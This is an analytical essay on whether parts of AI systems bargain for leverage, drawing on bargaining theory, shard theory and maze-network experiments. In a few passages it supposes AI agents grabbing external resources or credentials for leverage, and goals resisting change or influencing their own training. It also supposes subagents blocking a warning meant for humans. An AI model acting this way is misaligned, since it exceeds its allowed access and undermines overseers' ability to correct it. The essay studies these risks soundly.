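# Do the parts of AI systems compete for bargaining leverage?

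## What bargaining leverage is and how to tell whether a part is seeking it

Bargaining leverage is whatever lets a party obtain better terms in an agreement. Its most common source is a good fallback, which is what the party gets if the talks fail. For example, a worker with a second job offer can hold out for higher pay. Economists call the fallback the disagreement point, and negotiation teachers call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Since a better fallback tends to bring better terms, a party may engage in fallback-strengthening, which means spending time or money before the talks to improve its own fallback or worsen the other side's, even if it never expects to use its own.

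The same incentive could arise among the parts of an AI system, though "part" can mean very different things. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by gradient descent, a process that repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples and changes all the weights at once, each by a small amount chosen to reduce that error. Nobody designs the resulting computations by hand. Researchers who look inside a trained network sometimes find circuits, small groups of units that together do one recognisable job. Some networks also contain subnetworks called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. Circuits and experts are parts of a single network, but a part can also be a whole language-model agent, which is a text-producing network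 that a developer has equipped with tools, a memory and instructions so that it can act over many steps. Agents often work in teams and share a budget, a codebase or a queue of tasks.

The worry is that competition among the parts could lead the whole system to gather resources its task does not require. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide a computing budget, and each one's fallback if they fail to agree depends on what it can get elsewhere, such as spare machines or login credentials. Each then has a reason to gather these from outside the system just to get a better deal from the other. AI safety researchers already discuss instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which help an agent reach some further goal. Rivalry inside a system would be a separate cause of the same behaviour, even when the system's overall task required nothing extra. This is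 conjecture until someone shows that parts bargain and that their leverage comes from outside the system.

### How fallbacks move a split

The usual starting point is a rule that the mathematician John Nash derived in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who can both gain by cooperating in more than one way, and who are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about what the other wants. He then listed properties that a sensible outcome should have. The two would never settle on a deal if another deal left both better off. In a perfectly symmetrical situation, they would gain equally. Their choice would stay the same if some of the deals they didn't choose were unavailable, or if either person's satisfaction were measured in different units. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that makes the product of the two gains as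 large as possible, with each person's gain measured from what that person would have had without cooperation.

With money the rule becomes very simple. Let A and B have a sum S to divide, with fallbacks a and b. If A receives x, then A gains x − a and B gains S − x − b. These two gains always add up to S − a − b, and a product of two numbers with a constant total is largest when the numbers are equal. So each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains once both fallbacks have come off the top:

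x = a + (S − a − b)/2 = S/2 + (a − b)/2

A therefore gains half a unit in the split for every unit it adds to its own fallback or subtracts from B's.

If S = 100 and both fallbacks are 0, each side gets 50. Suppose A spends 10 of its own resources, which it can't recover, to raise its fallback to 40. The remaining 60 is split equally, so A gets 40 + 30 = 70 and nets 60, while B gets 30. If B also spends 10 to raise its fallback to 40, only 20 remains to split, so each side gets 50 again but nets 40.

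| | B does not pay | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| A does not pay | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 60 |
| A pays | A 60, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

A does better by paying whatever B does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if B has not paid, and 40 instead of 30 if B has. The same is true for B, so both pay and each ends up 10 worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Together they also hold alternatives worth 80 that neither will use. Under Nash's rule, paying is worthwhile whenever the improvement costs less than half of what it adds to the fallback, so neither side would have a reason to pay 20 or more for the same 40.

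By the same arithmetic, a party can also gain leverage by damaging the other side's fallback. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, discusses a related rule called the CoCo value. Under that rule, if a party acquires an option that it does not care about but its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not using it. Everyone then has an incentive to invent nastier ways of hurting everyone else, purely to influence the negotiations. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a model Nash built in 1953, in which each player first makes a binding threat about what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats then serve as the fallbacks for the bargaining. The threats must be binding because if a player could quietly drop its threat once the talks had failed, the other side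 would have no reason to make concessions to avoid it.

### Alternatives that change nothing

An alternative often doesn't shift the split, although the calculation above assumes that it does. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticised economists for plugging outside options, which are alternatives a party can leave for during the bargaining, into Nash's formula as if they were disagreement payoffs. They analysed bargaining as a sequence of strategic moves and predicted that an outside option won't affect the final deal unless the party would really leave for it. This prediction, which economists call the outside-option principle, did well against the conventional one in the experiment.

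Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains the logic with a house sale. Aruna would sell for as little as £50,000 and Mohan would pay as much as £70,000. They are equally impatient, so they settle on £60,000. Now suppose another buyer has made Aruna a firm offer of £59,000. Mohan can ignore any threat to take it, because she would rather have his £60,000. If the other offer were £62,000, she would take it over £60,000, so Mohan would have to match it, but he would have no reason to add more than a penny.

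The principle removes the dilemma in the example where A and B are dividing 100. An alternative worth 40 doesn't increase the share of a party that would get 50 anyway, so if A paid 10 for one, A would end up with 40 instead of 50. Paying 10 would make sense only if the alternative were worth more than 60.

Both treatments of a fallback are correct, for different kinds of failure. In the survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, talks can fail in three ways: a party walks out, an outside event cuts the talks short, or the disagreement drags on. What a party would get by walking out only sets a minimum for its share. What it would get if an outside event ended the talks, or what it receives while the disagreement lasts, goes into Nash's formula, so even a small increase changes the split. Muthoo calls what a party gains during the disagreement its inside option; Aruna's is the pleasure of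 living in her house until it sells. How much a party loses by waiting matters for similar reasons. A union can build up a strike fund before wage talks, and a firm can build up stock. Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before it took on the miners' union.

The distinction between inside and outside options also applies to software. An agent has an inside option if it can keep running jobs on its own machine while it negotiates over a shared one, and a faster machine of its own would give it more leverage. If it could only quit the team and work elsewhere, it has an outside option, which may give it no leverage.

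The principle is fragile because its predictions depend on exactly who may leave and when. In the face-to-face version, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. If a party can instead leave after its own offer is refused, as in a quick telephone deal, several outcomes become possible, including some in which the threat to leave works. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, studied a seller facing two buyers, one of whom values the good more. The principle predicts a single price, the greater of half the higher value and the full lower value. They found that very patient players could settle in equilibrium on any price from half the higher value up to all of it. Watson, in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, found equilibria that violate the principle in the opposite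 direction. When the outside option is worth nearly as much as agreement, its holder may get significantly less than it would without the option.

### Rules that weaken the incentive

Whoever chooses how much the split depends on fallbacks, whether the parties or the system's designer, also chooses how much a party gains by improving its own. Suppose A's share of the 100 is 50 plus a fraction k of the difference between the fallbacks (A's minus the other party's). Nash's rule sets k at one half. For any k, raising A's fallback by 40 adds 40k to its share, so spending 10 to do so is worthwhile only if k is above one quarter. At k = 0, each party gets 50 regardless of fallbacks, so anything spent on leverage is lost.

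In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) model two parties that claim the same land. Each divides its labour between production and guns, which improve its chances in a fight. They then settle peacefully by a rule known in advance. One rule gives both parties the same gain over what they would expect from fighting. Another, equal sacrifice, makes both give up the same amount relative to the best deal they could have hoped for, so the prospect of a fight affects the result only indirectly. Identical parties each get half the land under either rule, but they build fewer guns under equal sacrifice and so are better off. Anbarci et al. conclude that norms against making threats may save resources.

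That ranking depends on diminishing returns to land, so it does not hold in every setting. When two parties divide a fixed sum of money, equal sacrifice gives the same shares as Nash's formula, so A and B would gain nothing by adopting equal sacrifice. The ranking can also fail when the two parties are very different. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, added trade between the parties after the settlement. In their model, Nash's rule always led to some arming, but at least one of the other rules they compared led to none when the gains from trade were large enough.

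The balance of power also affects how much a party invests in leverage. In *Investing in Outside Options in Bargaining* (De Magistris, 2021), a buyer can search at some cost for a better price elsewhere before negotiating with a seller. If the negotiation favours the buyer, the price equals the seller's cost and the buyer has no reason to search. If it favours the seller, the buyer searches more than is efficient, and sometimes the two fail to trade although both could have gained. This is nearly the reverse of the hold-up problem, in which a party invests too little because its partner will capture part of the return. A contract signed before the search can help by guaranteeing a low price to a buyer who does not look elsewhere.

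Diffractor instead proposes counting a fallback only if it is what each side would really do, for its own benefit, if the talks failed. This would exclude a threat that would hurt the side making it and exists only to frighten the other. Diffractor acknowledges that the proposal is incomplete, since several sets of fallbacks can pass the test and the rule gives no way to choose among them. The rule also wouldn't exclude A's investment, because A really would take the alternative worth 40 if the talks failed.

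### Four conditions for seeking leverage

AI agents could have more ways to prepare for bargaining than people do. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents that will contest a resource, such as computing power to be divided among stakeholders. Before the bargaining starts, each can bind itself to a way of bargaining, open or close channels of information about the other, or develop new capabilities. In the model, the agents may mispredict each other, so they need not end up both paying 10 and canceling each other out. They could do worse by committing to demands that cannot both be met.

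A model like this describes what agents might have reason to do. We need four conditions to decide whether a part of an AI system is actually doing it.

1. The parts have separate stakes, so that one can do better while another does worse.
2. They divide something, and the split depends on their fallbacks.
3. A part can take some action, at a cost, that improves its own fallback or worsens another's.
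4. It takes that action for the sake of the split.

A developer can easily give language-model agents separate stakes by instructing each one to serve a different client. Separate stakes are much harder to establish inside a single network, because gradient descent adjusts every weight to reduce one shared error, so a circuit has no score of its own. To show that circuits compete, one has to name what a circuit gets more of when it wins, presumably influence over the network's output, and show that it acts to get it. Shard theory, which describes a network's values as learned computations that certain contexts trigger, is one attempt to identify such stakes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a useful minimum standard by defining agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A circuit that would do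 the same thing regardless of the consequences has no stake in the usual sense.

An experimenter can measure whether a split depends on fallbacks by changing a fallback and watching the terms. That doesn't show whether a part can change its own fallback, which many negotiation tests rule out by design. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected more than 25,000 negotiations between language-model agents in scenarios from business-school courses. Each side has a private fallback that it receives if six rounds pass without a deal, and its score is its share of the gains above both fallbacks. The agents therefore have reason to care about fallbacks, but the scenario sets them in advance and no move in the game improves them. An agent might lie about its fallback, but that would change only what the other side believes.

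The hardest thing to show is that a part acts in order to influence the split. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that does not require reading the agent's mind. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it.

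The corresponding test for leverage is to fix the split in advance by telling A that it will receive, say, 50 or 70, whatever its fallback turns out to be. If A then stops giving something up for a better fallback, it was doing so to move the split. If it continues, it had some other reason. One ordinary reason is insurance, since a party that expects the talks to collapse expects to need its fallback.

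The test has limits. An agent can have several reasons at once, as Ward and colleagues illustrate with a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. An agent that stockpiles computing time both to use it and to bargain with it may go on stockpiling after the split is settled, so the test should measure how much it gathers as well as whether it gathers at all. An agent that has not understood that the split is final will behave as if it were still open. Behaviour also reveals intention reliably only in an agent that would always find its best course of action when circumstances change, which is a demanding condition for a language model. A circuit in a trained network with frozen weights cannot adapt unless it already contains some response to the new situation. Testing it may require training two networks, one with the split fixed and one with it open, and comparing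 what they learn.

### Behaviour that looks like leverage-seeking

Training feedback is the most likely source of false alarms inside a network. A part that the network uses more receives more training, improves, and so gets used even more, while the other parts receive less training and fall behind. This can look like one part gaining leverage over the others. The fixed-split test is unreliable here because forcing the network to use all the parts equally would also stop the loop. The favoured part gives up nothing to improve its fallback, which is better evidence that it isn't seeking leverage. Its advantage comes from being used, so no strategy is needed to explain it.

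Among agents, seeking leverage is more often confused with seeking immediate gain. An agent that takes most of a shared budget may simply have work to do with it. The money may also leave it better placed in some later negotiation, but only as a side effect. Such an agent would take just as much if no negotiation were coming, which an experimenter can check by removing the negotiation. Taking so much can still do serious harm, and the natural remedy is to cap how much each agent may take, since changing the bargaining rule would not affect this behavior.

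Agents can also interfere with each other by accident. Two agents may reserve the same machine or overwrite each other's files because neither knows what the other is doing. To an observer, this can look like sabotage meant to worsen the other agent's fallback. Fixing the shares in advance may stop these collisions as well as leverage-seeking, because an agreed allocation also tells each agent what to expect from the other. A cleaner test is to let each agent see the other's plans while leaving the shares open to negotiation. If the collisions stop, the problem was miscoordination. An agent seeking leverage would have no reason to stop, and could use its rival's plans to target its interference more precisely.

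## Shard theory and the maze-solving network

Shard theory is an attempt to identify what circuits might have at stake. Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and other alignment researchers proposed it in 2022 for both people and trained networks. A shard is a learned computation that pushes behaviour in some direction when certain situations trigger it. A person's taste for doughnuts would be one shard and the wish to be thin another. Some of these researchers go further and describe shards that negotiate, form coalitions and keep their rivals weak, which would be leverage-seeking inside a single mind.

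### How reinforcement builds shards

The theory concerns reinforcement learning, in which a network acts and sometimes receives a reward, and a training algorithm makes whatever came before the reward more likely in similar situations. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) explains the process with the example of a baby who moves at random until a lollipop lands on his tongue. The sugar sets off an inborn reward circuit, which strengthens whatever brain activity was new in the last half minute or so. Some of that activity produced useful movements, such as reaching for a bright red disc, and some produced only twitching. Reaching leads to more lollipops and grows stronger, while twitching never builds up because it comes before bad results as often as good ones. If crying later brings a lollipop within reach, crying and reaching become linked, and over the years such links grow into a large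 computation that responds to many signs of sweets.

A shard formed this way repeats the behaviour that used to come before reward, rather than aiming at reward itself, and may continue after the rewards stop. That gives it something like a stake, since a lollipop shard pushes towards lollipops regardless of the baby's other shards.

How the pushes combine is much less settled. Shards are usually described as bidding for plans, which means that each active shard raises the chance that the mind's planner will settle on a plan leading to what that shard favours. A juice shard might do this by bringing juice to mind in situations where thinking of juice has led to drinking it before. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (Leon Lang, 2023) describes a simpler version for networks. Each shard scores the possible actions independently, the network adds up the scores, and the softmax function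 turns the totals into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the action with the highest total is the most likely and every other action keeps some chance.

Adding up scores isn't bargaining. Each shard's score counts for the same amount whatever the others do, and the shards make no agreement that could fail, so nothing corresponds to a fallback. To bargain, at least some shards would have to predict each other and settle on terms.

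### Udell's scheming shards

Udell believes that large shards can do this. In his account, small shards are little more than reflexes, but the large ones together make up most of the outer brain and can contain rich models of the world. They can affect things only through their connections with each other, the body's movements and the brain's practice at predicting what it will perceive. He suggests treating them as players in a negotiation game who are partly in conflict and partly on the same side, and writes that they become "intelligent enough to scheme at the other shards".

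Udell's main example is someone with an offer from a top law school. She turns it down because she dislikes her own egotistical streak and fears that the world of prestigious law would feed it, although the salary would have helped with her other goals. Udell explains that her egotistical shard would have been strongly reinforced there, so her other shards use their joint control over her behaviour to refuse while they still have a veto. He gives the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin. They can foresee that a hugely strengthened drug shard would leave nothing for their other values. A drinker who alternates between binges and carefully avoiding the bar has a coalition of shards that keeps away from reminders of alcohol, and an alcohol shard that takes over when a reminder gets through.

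If Udell is right about what happens in her head, the law-school case meets all four conditions. The shards have different aims, they divide control over her future behaviour, refusing costs money, and they refuse in order to keep a rival's share small rather than to improve their own position.

A simpler explanation fits the refusal equally well. Udell calls the refusal mysterious if a person is a single agent with fixed goals, but such an agent also has good reason to avoid anything that would change its goals, because its changed self would no longer pursue them. Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the view that a wide range of agents would protect their goals for this reason. We therefore can't tell from the student's refusal whether several parts of her outvoted one or she protected her goals as a single agent. A choice that served nearly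 all her values badly and increased the influence of just one would be better evidence.

Udell also wonders whether shards could interfere with learning more directly. The brain constantly trains itself on what it attends to, so a shard might stop certain thoughts from gaining strength by keeping them out of mind. He calls this idea underexplained and thinks shard theory as a whole will probably not work out. He is interested in it because he hopes that if training gave an AI system even a few shards that cared about human values, those shards could bargain on our behalf as the system grew smarter. Even a small share of a very large future might be worth a lot, so the shards' bargaining strength would matter a great deal.

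### Baker's table of bids

In *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, Garrett Baker (2022) complained that nobody could quantify the theory's concepts, which made any particular explanation hard to disprove. He sketched an agent with one shard, Fatman, that favours eating doughnuts and another, Littleboy, that favours being thin. The surroundings determine how many bids each shard has to spend on actions.

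| Context | Fatman's bids | Littleboy's bids |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

(Baker's text gives Littleboy a slight edge in the unremarkable room, although his table has the two level.)

Several contexts can apply at once. With one doughnut in the room and another next door, Fatman might have 10 + 5 = 15 bids, or 10 × 5 = 50, or fewer than 15 if the second doughnut adds little information beyond the first. Baker leaves the question of how contexts combine to experiment. He also leaves open whether shards can see each other's plans or bind themselves to a course of action, though he suspects that real trained agents may be too simple to make binding commitments.

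When a reader asked what the theory predicts, Baker answered with the example of an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Suppose one of its shards heads for the cheese and another for the top-right corner, and their bids depend on the distance to the cheese or the time since the start. The model fails if no consistent rule linking contexts to bids predicts what the agent does. It also fails if the only rule that works is a list of the agent's move in every possible situation, since anyone could write such a list for any agent.

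The table also lets us describe what seeking leverage would look like. Littleboy's bids rise from 1 to 10 in front of a mirror. If the agent made a detour to a mirror before entering a room with a doughnut, and had no other reason to go there, Littleboy would be accepting the detour to increase its later bids. But training can produce similar behaviour as a habit. Baker's suggested rewards include 1 point for eating a doughnut, a loss of 10 points some steps later, and half a point for avoiding a room with a doughnut in it. An agent trained on these rewards would learn to stay out of doughnut rooms because doing so earns more reward, whether or not any part of it was keeping Fatman away from its triggers.

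### Will the agentic shards win?

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan set out the main claims of shard theory and his doubts about them. One of the claims is that agentic shards will seize power. An agentic shard pursues its goal strategically in every context instead of waiting for a trigger. In Chan's example, a shard for being healthy steers a person away from the sweet shop, so the shard for sweets never fires. Training strengthens shards that fire before a reward, so the health shard continues to grow while the shard for sweets does not.

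Chan illustrates the result with a toy model of two shards. Each shard has a single score, and a softmax over the scores gives the probability that the agent follows each shard. Only the gap between the scores matters. If the weaker shard's score is d points lower, the agent follows that shard with probability 1/(1 + e^d).

| Points behind | How often the agent follows the weaker shard |
|---|---|
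| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.2% |

A shard can lose influence even if its score stays the same. If the sweets shard stays at 3 while the health shard rises from 3 to 5, the agent follows the sweets shard about 12% of the time. If the health shard reaches 7, that drops to about 2%.

Training feedback alone can create such a gap, without either shard acting on the other. Suppose the agent earns the same reward whichever shard it follows, and the shard it followed then gains 0.1 points. If the health shard starts 0.2 points ahead, the agent follows it 55% of the time, so its score rises faster on average and the agent follows it even more often. If both scores rise at their average rates, the gap reaches 2 points after about 50 rounds and 4 points after about 73.

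Standard training algorithms offset much of this particular loop, because they make smaller adjustments in favour of an action that was already likely. They still widen the gap whenever one option scores higher than the other. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) consider a language model that gives one of two kinds of answer. In their idealised version of training, each update widens the gap by the size of the training step times the difference between the two answers' scores. If that amount is 0.1, the lower-scoring answer falls from 50% to 12% after 20 updates and 2% after 40. It follows the same curve as in Chan's toy model, even though this version of training has no feedback loop.

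A health shard might steer away from the shop to avoid eating sweets today or to keep the sweets shard weak. The first motive is enough to explain the behavior, and only the second would make it strategic. To distinguish them, an experimenter could train two networks, one normally and one with the sweets shard's weights frozen so that it can't grow. A health shard concerned only with today's sweets would learn to avoid the shop equally in both. If the avoidance were weaker in the frozen version, part of the avoidance in the normal network must have been aimed at limiting the sweets shard's growth.

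Chan's own description of bidding makes that kind of aim seem unlikely in most shards. He writes that, by default, shards do no planning of their own and only carry out strategies that reinforcement has taught them. A juice shard that has never drawn the planner's attention to a juice pouch is no more likely to try doing so than to make any other random move. On this view, a shard would learn to undermine a rival only if doing so had come before rewards, and the reward depends on how well the whole agent does. Deliberate scheming requires the large planning shards that Udell describes. Chan knew of no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a given agent, so there was no way to check whether a network contains any.

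He also doubts that powerful shards would necessarily fight. An agent might become more coherent because one shard grabs power, or because its shards merge and reconcile. The question remains open among people who follow the theory. In the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026), one participant is still unsure whether the theory is meant to describe agents after the agentic shards have won or only an intermediate stage. Another thinks it describes current language models fairly well but expects smarter systems to become more coherent and stop fitting it.

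A merger would also need terms, and here shard theory comes closest to bargaining theory. Lang describes a proposal by Turner in which shards that have come to understand each other agree on a "values handshake". They stop competing and divide the future according to each one's chances of winning an all-out conflict. Those chances are the shards' fallbacks. If a shard with a 30% chance of winning received 30% of the future, then a shard that expected the handshake could gain by improving its odds first, even if no fight ever took place. Lang neither accepts nor rejects the proposal, and notes that it goes far beyond both the theory's formal development and the evidence about AI systems.

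### Ngo's coalitions

Ngo makes bargaining the centre of his account. He begins with a conflict between two tendencies that he expects in intelligent agents, one to preserve the goals they have and one to tidy those goals into a simpler system. Learning makes the conflict unavoidable. A medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven must drop or reinterpret that goal if he comes to think that souls don't exist. In Ngo's "coalitional frame" the parts of the agent settle such questions by bargaining. It has three premises:

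1. An agent's goals act like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests, including their survival.
2. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic. Bargaining between this goal and the ordinary ones shapes how the ordinary ones develop.
3. Incentives from outside don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they do affect the goals' bargaining positions and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

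If these hold, a crude goal can keep its influence over much more sophisticated ones because it gained that influence early. Ngo compares this to the influence his childhood goals still have on him.

An obvious objection to the second premise is that gradient descent determines what a network's parts become, regardless of any bargain among them. Ngo replies that in the long run AI systems will have several ways to influence their own training. A system might choose or write the data it learns from, or persuade people to change how they train it. It might also control what it tries out, or how it thinks, so that the updates change it in ways it prefers.

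This answers the objection for whole systems better than for their parts. Writing training data and persuading people are actions of a complete AI system. A single goal could use them to its own advantage only if it already controlled much of the system's behaviour, and Ngo doesn't explain how it would get that control. His first premise has a similar weakness. When he wrote, people still debated whether even a whole AI system understands its own situation, and he grants that this premise becomes less plausible for simpler parts.

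The third premise raises the question of enforcement, because a network has no internal equivalent of a court. A later version of an agent may find an earlier version's promises burdensome and based on poor information. Ngo suggests that agents might keep such promises out of a kind of loyalty to themselves, since an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can hardly expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. He leaves open whether this would work.

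His most useful example of leverage is a subagent that shares human values. It might gain influence over an AI's behaviour because it could easily warn people that the other subagents are misaligned, even if it never does. The others would face that warning if they refused a deal, so their fallback is worse. This leverage also comes from outside the system, but here the source is human attention, and people would welcome the result.

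Whether the threat would work depends on what would happen after a warning. If people responded by retraining the whole system, the subagent that raised the alarm might lose as much as the rest. The others could then doubt that it would ever speak up, unless it could commit to doing so. All the subagents also share one set of outputs, so the others might be able to block the message and would have reason to prepare for that. Ngo mentions the CoCo value as one possible model of such bargaining, and making threats is advantageous under that rule. He describes the whole frame as speculative and vague, and he reports no experiment testing it.

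### A network with two goals

Turner and several colleagues had meanwhile looked for shards in a real network. Their paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), studied an agent very like the one in Baker's example. Another team had used reinforcement learning to train it to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The network had 3.5 million weights and saw the whole maze as a small picture. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned nearly the same rewards. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead.

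The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to reach it. Seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger cheese-seeking, much as shard theory predicts.

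By Baker's standard, this is a modest success for the theory. A short rule linking contexts to choices predicted behaviour better than guessing but got more than one choice in six wrong.

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network, where the picture of the maze has become 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 squares by 16. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values marked the position of the cheese. To check that the network used these channels, they replaced the values in them with values from a different maze. The swap changed the network's preferred move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same position.

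The researchers could also steer the network. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage to a high value, in one of the 11 channels, often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze as if the cheese were there. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and changing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than changing one. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must contain other cheese-seeking machinery that they didn't find.

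The experiment shows that one trained network can have several goals, that the situation helps decide which one it follows, and that at least one of them depends on identifiable parts of the network. The researchers did not test whether the parts serving one goal weaken the parts serving another. They never located a circuit for the corner, but they found that adding one pattern of activity drew the agent towards the corner and subtracting another made it ignore the cheese. To their surprise, doing both at once produced both effects. If the two goals had been suppressing each other, one might have expected the interventions to interfere. This is weak evidence against suppression, though, because the interventions came from outside the network and both favoured the corner.

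### Later searches for competing values

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a similar project in Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent had about 5 million weights, and its activity revealed nothing about its next goal beyond what was already clear from what it could see. Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting only 500 to 50,000 weights was enough to make the original perform as well on the new goal as the retrained copy.

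When the researcher transplanted the weights for two goals together, the agent mostly pursued both. This was true even for similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, whose sets of weights overlapped, making them an obvious place to look for conflict. The researcher thinks the transplants may have strengthened something like shards, meaning immediate reactions to certain situations, and found no sign of long-term planning. Without such planning, it's hard to see how strategic conflict between goals could arise.

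The clearest case of one value limiting another comes from a different set of mazes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then trained many of them on a second object. They then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the agent came to value red more than usual, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

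In a simple numerical example of their explanation, an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the target object is worth less than 4, training makes up the shortfall by adding equally to the values of its colour and shape, then stops.

| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
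| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

After the first stage of the two-stage training, red is already worth 2, so a red cross starts halfway to the target. The second stage adds the missing 2 points by raising red and crosses by 1 each, which leaves crosses with half the value they would otherwise have had. In the full model, some features also learn faster than others, and training on one can change the value of another. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a bell that later sounds along with the light.

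As in the law-school example, an established value limited the growth of a new one, but the agent did nothing to bring this about. Acting on the old value already earned most of the reward, so training had little left to correct. Brown and Young measured what agents chose without looking for circuits, and they trained each agent only once. A version of their model that ignored training order fitted the data almost as well, so training order accounts for only a small part of the agents' preferences. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer strategy just because an established value limits the growth of others.

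Training objectives can also conflict in language models. Lu and Jiang trained small models to be accurate, concise and clear, using nine established ways of combining the three rewards. In one model, nearly every method made the answers shorter and clearer while accuracy fell from its peak. In another model trained the same way, most methods improved all three. They suggest that easily improved objectives can dominate the combined score while a harder one lags. This effect doesn't require any part of the model to bargain for leverage.

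Other researchers look for values in trained language models. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares values that a model expresses unprompted with values it is prompted to express, and identifies neurons shared by both and neurons specific to each. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that pushing a model's internal activity towards one value can also strengthen compatible values and suppress opposing ones, especially with methods that better capture how human values are related. Both papers locate something that corresponds to a value, but researchers supply the push in such experiments.

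Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, come closest to measuring a contest. They wrote requests that set one value against another, such as a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional, where helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm. Their method scores each of ten values from the model's internal activity and predicts which value will prevail from the difference between two scores. It predicted the outcomes for pairs of values it had not been fitted to with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they pushed one model's internal activity towards either value in a pair, the outcome moved in the intended direction for all eight pairs they tried. The average shift was 42.8 points, as scored by another AI model, against 3.2 for pushes in random directions.

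The method measures only differences between values, so any gain for one automatically counts as a loss for another, whether or not the ten values are competing for control. A single direction in the model's activity also provided most of the predictive power, and adding a second improved predictions very little. The model shifts along that direction mainly between helpfulness or respect for autonomy at one end and protective values such as privacy at the other. This looks more like one adjustable balance than ten competing values, though several separate circuits could still contribute to it.

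Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* that models readily rearrange the values they express to suit a task, and that pressure shifts them towards security and achieving goals. Some values were harder to redirect than others. As in the maze, the model's behaviour depends on the situation, but here the experimenters supplied it. A part that sought leverage would have to create a favourable situation for itself.

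### What leverage would look like in the maze

The maze network's two goals conflict at the decision square, so the first of the four conditions arguably holds if we count influence over the next move as a circuit's stake. The second is harder to defend, because the choice depends on distances and nothing in the network corresponds to an agreement or to how well each goal would be achieved without one.

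The third condition might be met even though the network's weights were frozen, because the agent can change what it sees by walking. The agent is more likely to pursue cheese when cheese is nearby, so the cheese circuit could gain influence if the agent moved closer to the cheese. Normally, such a move doesn't show that the circuit is competing for influence, because walking towards the cheese is also how the agent gets it.

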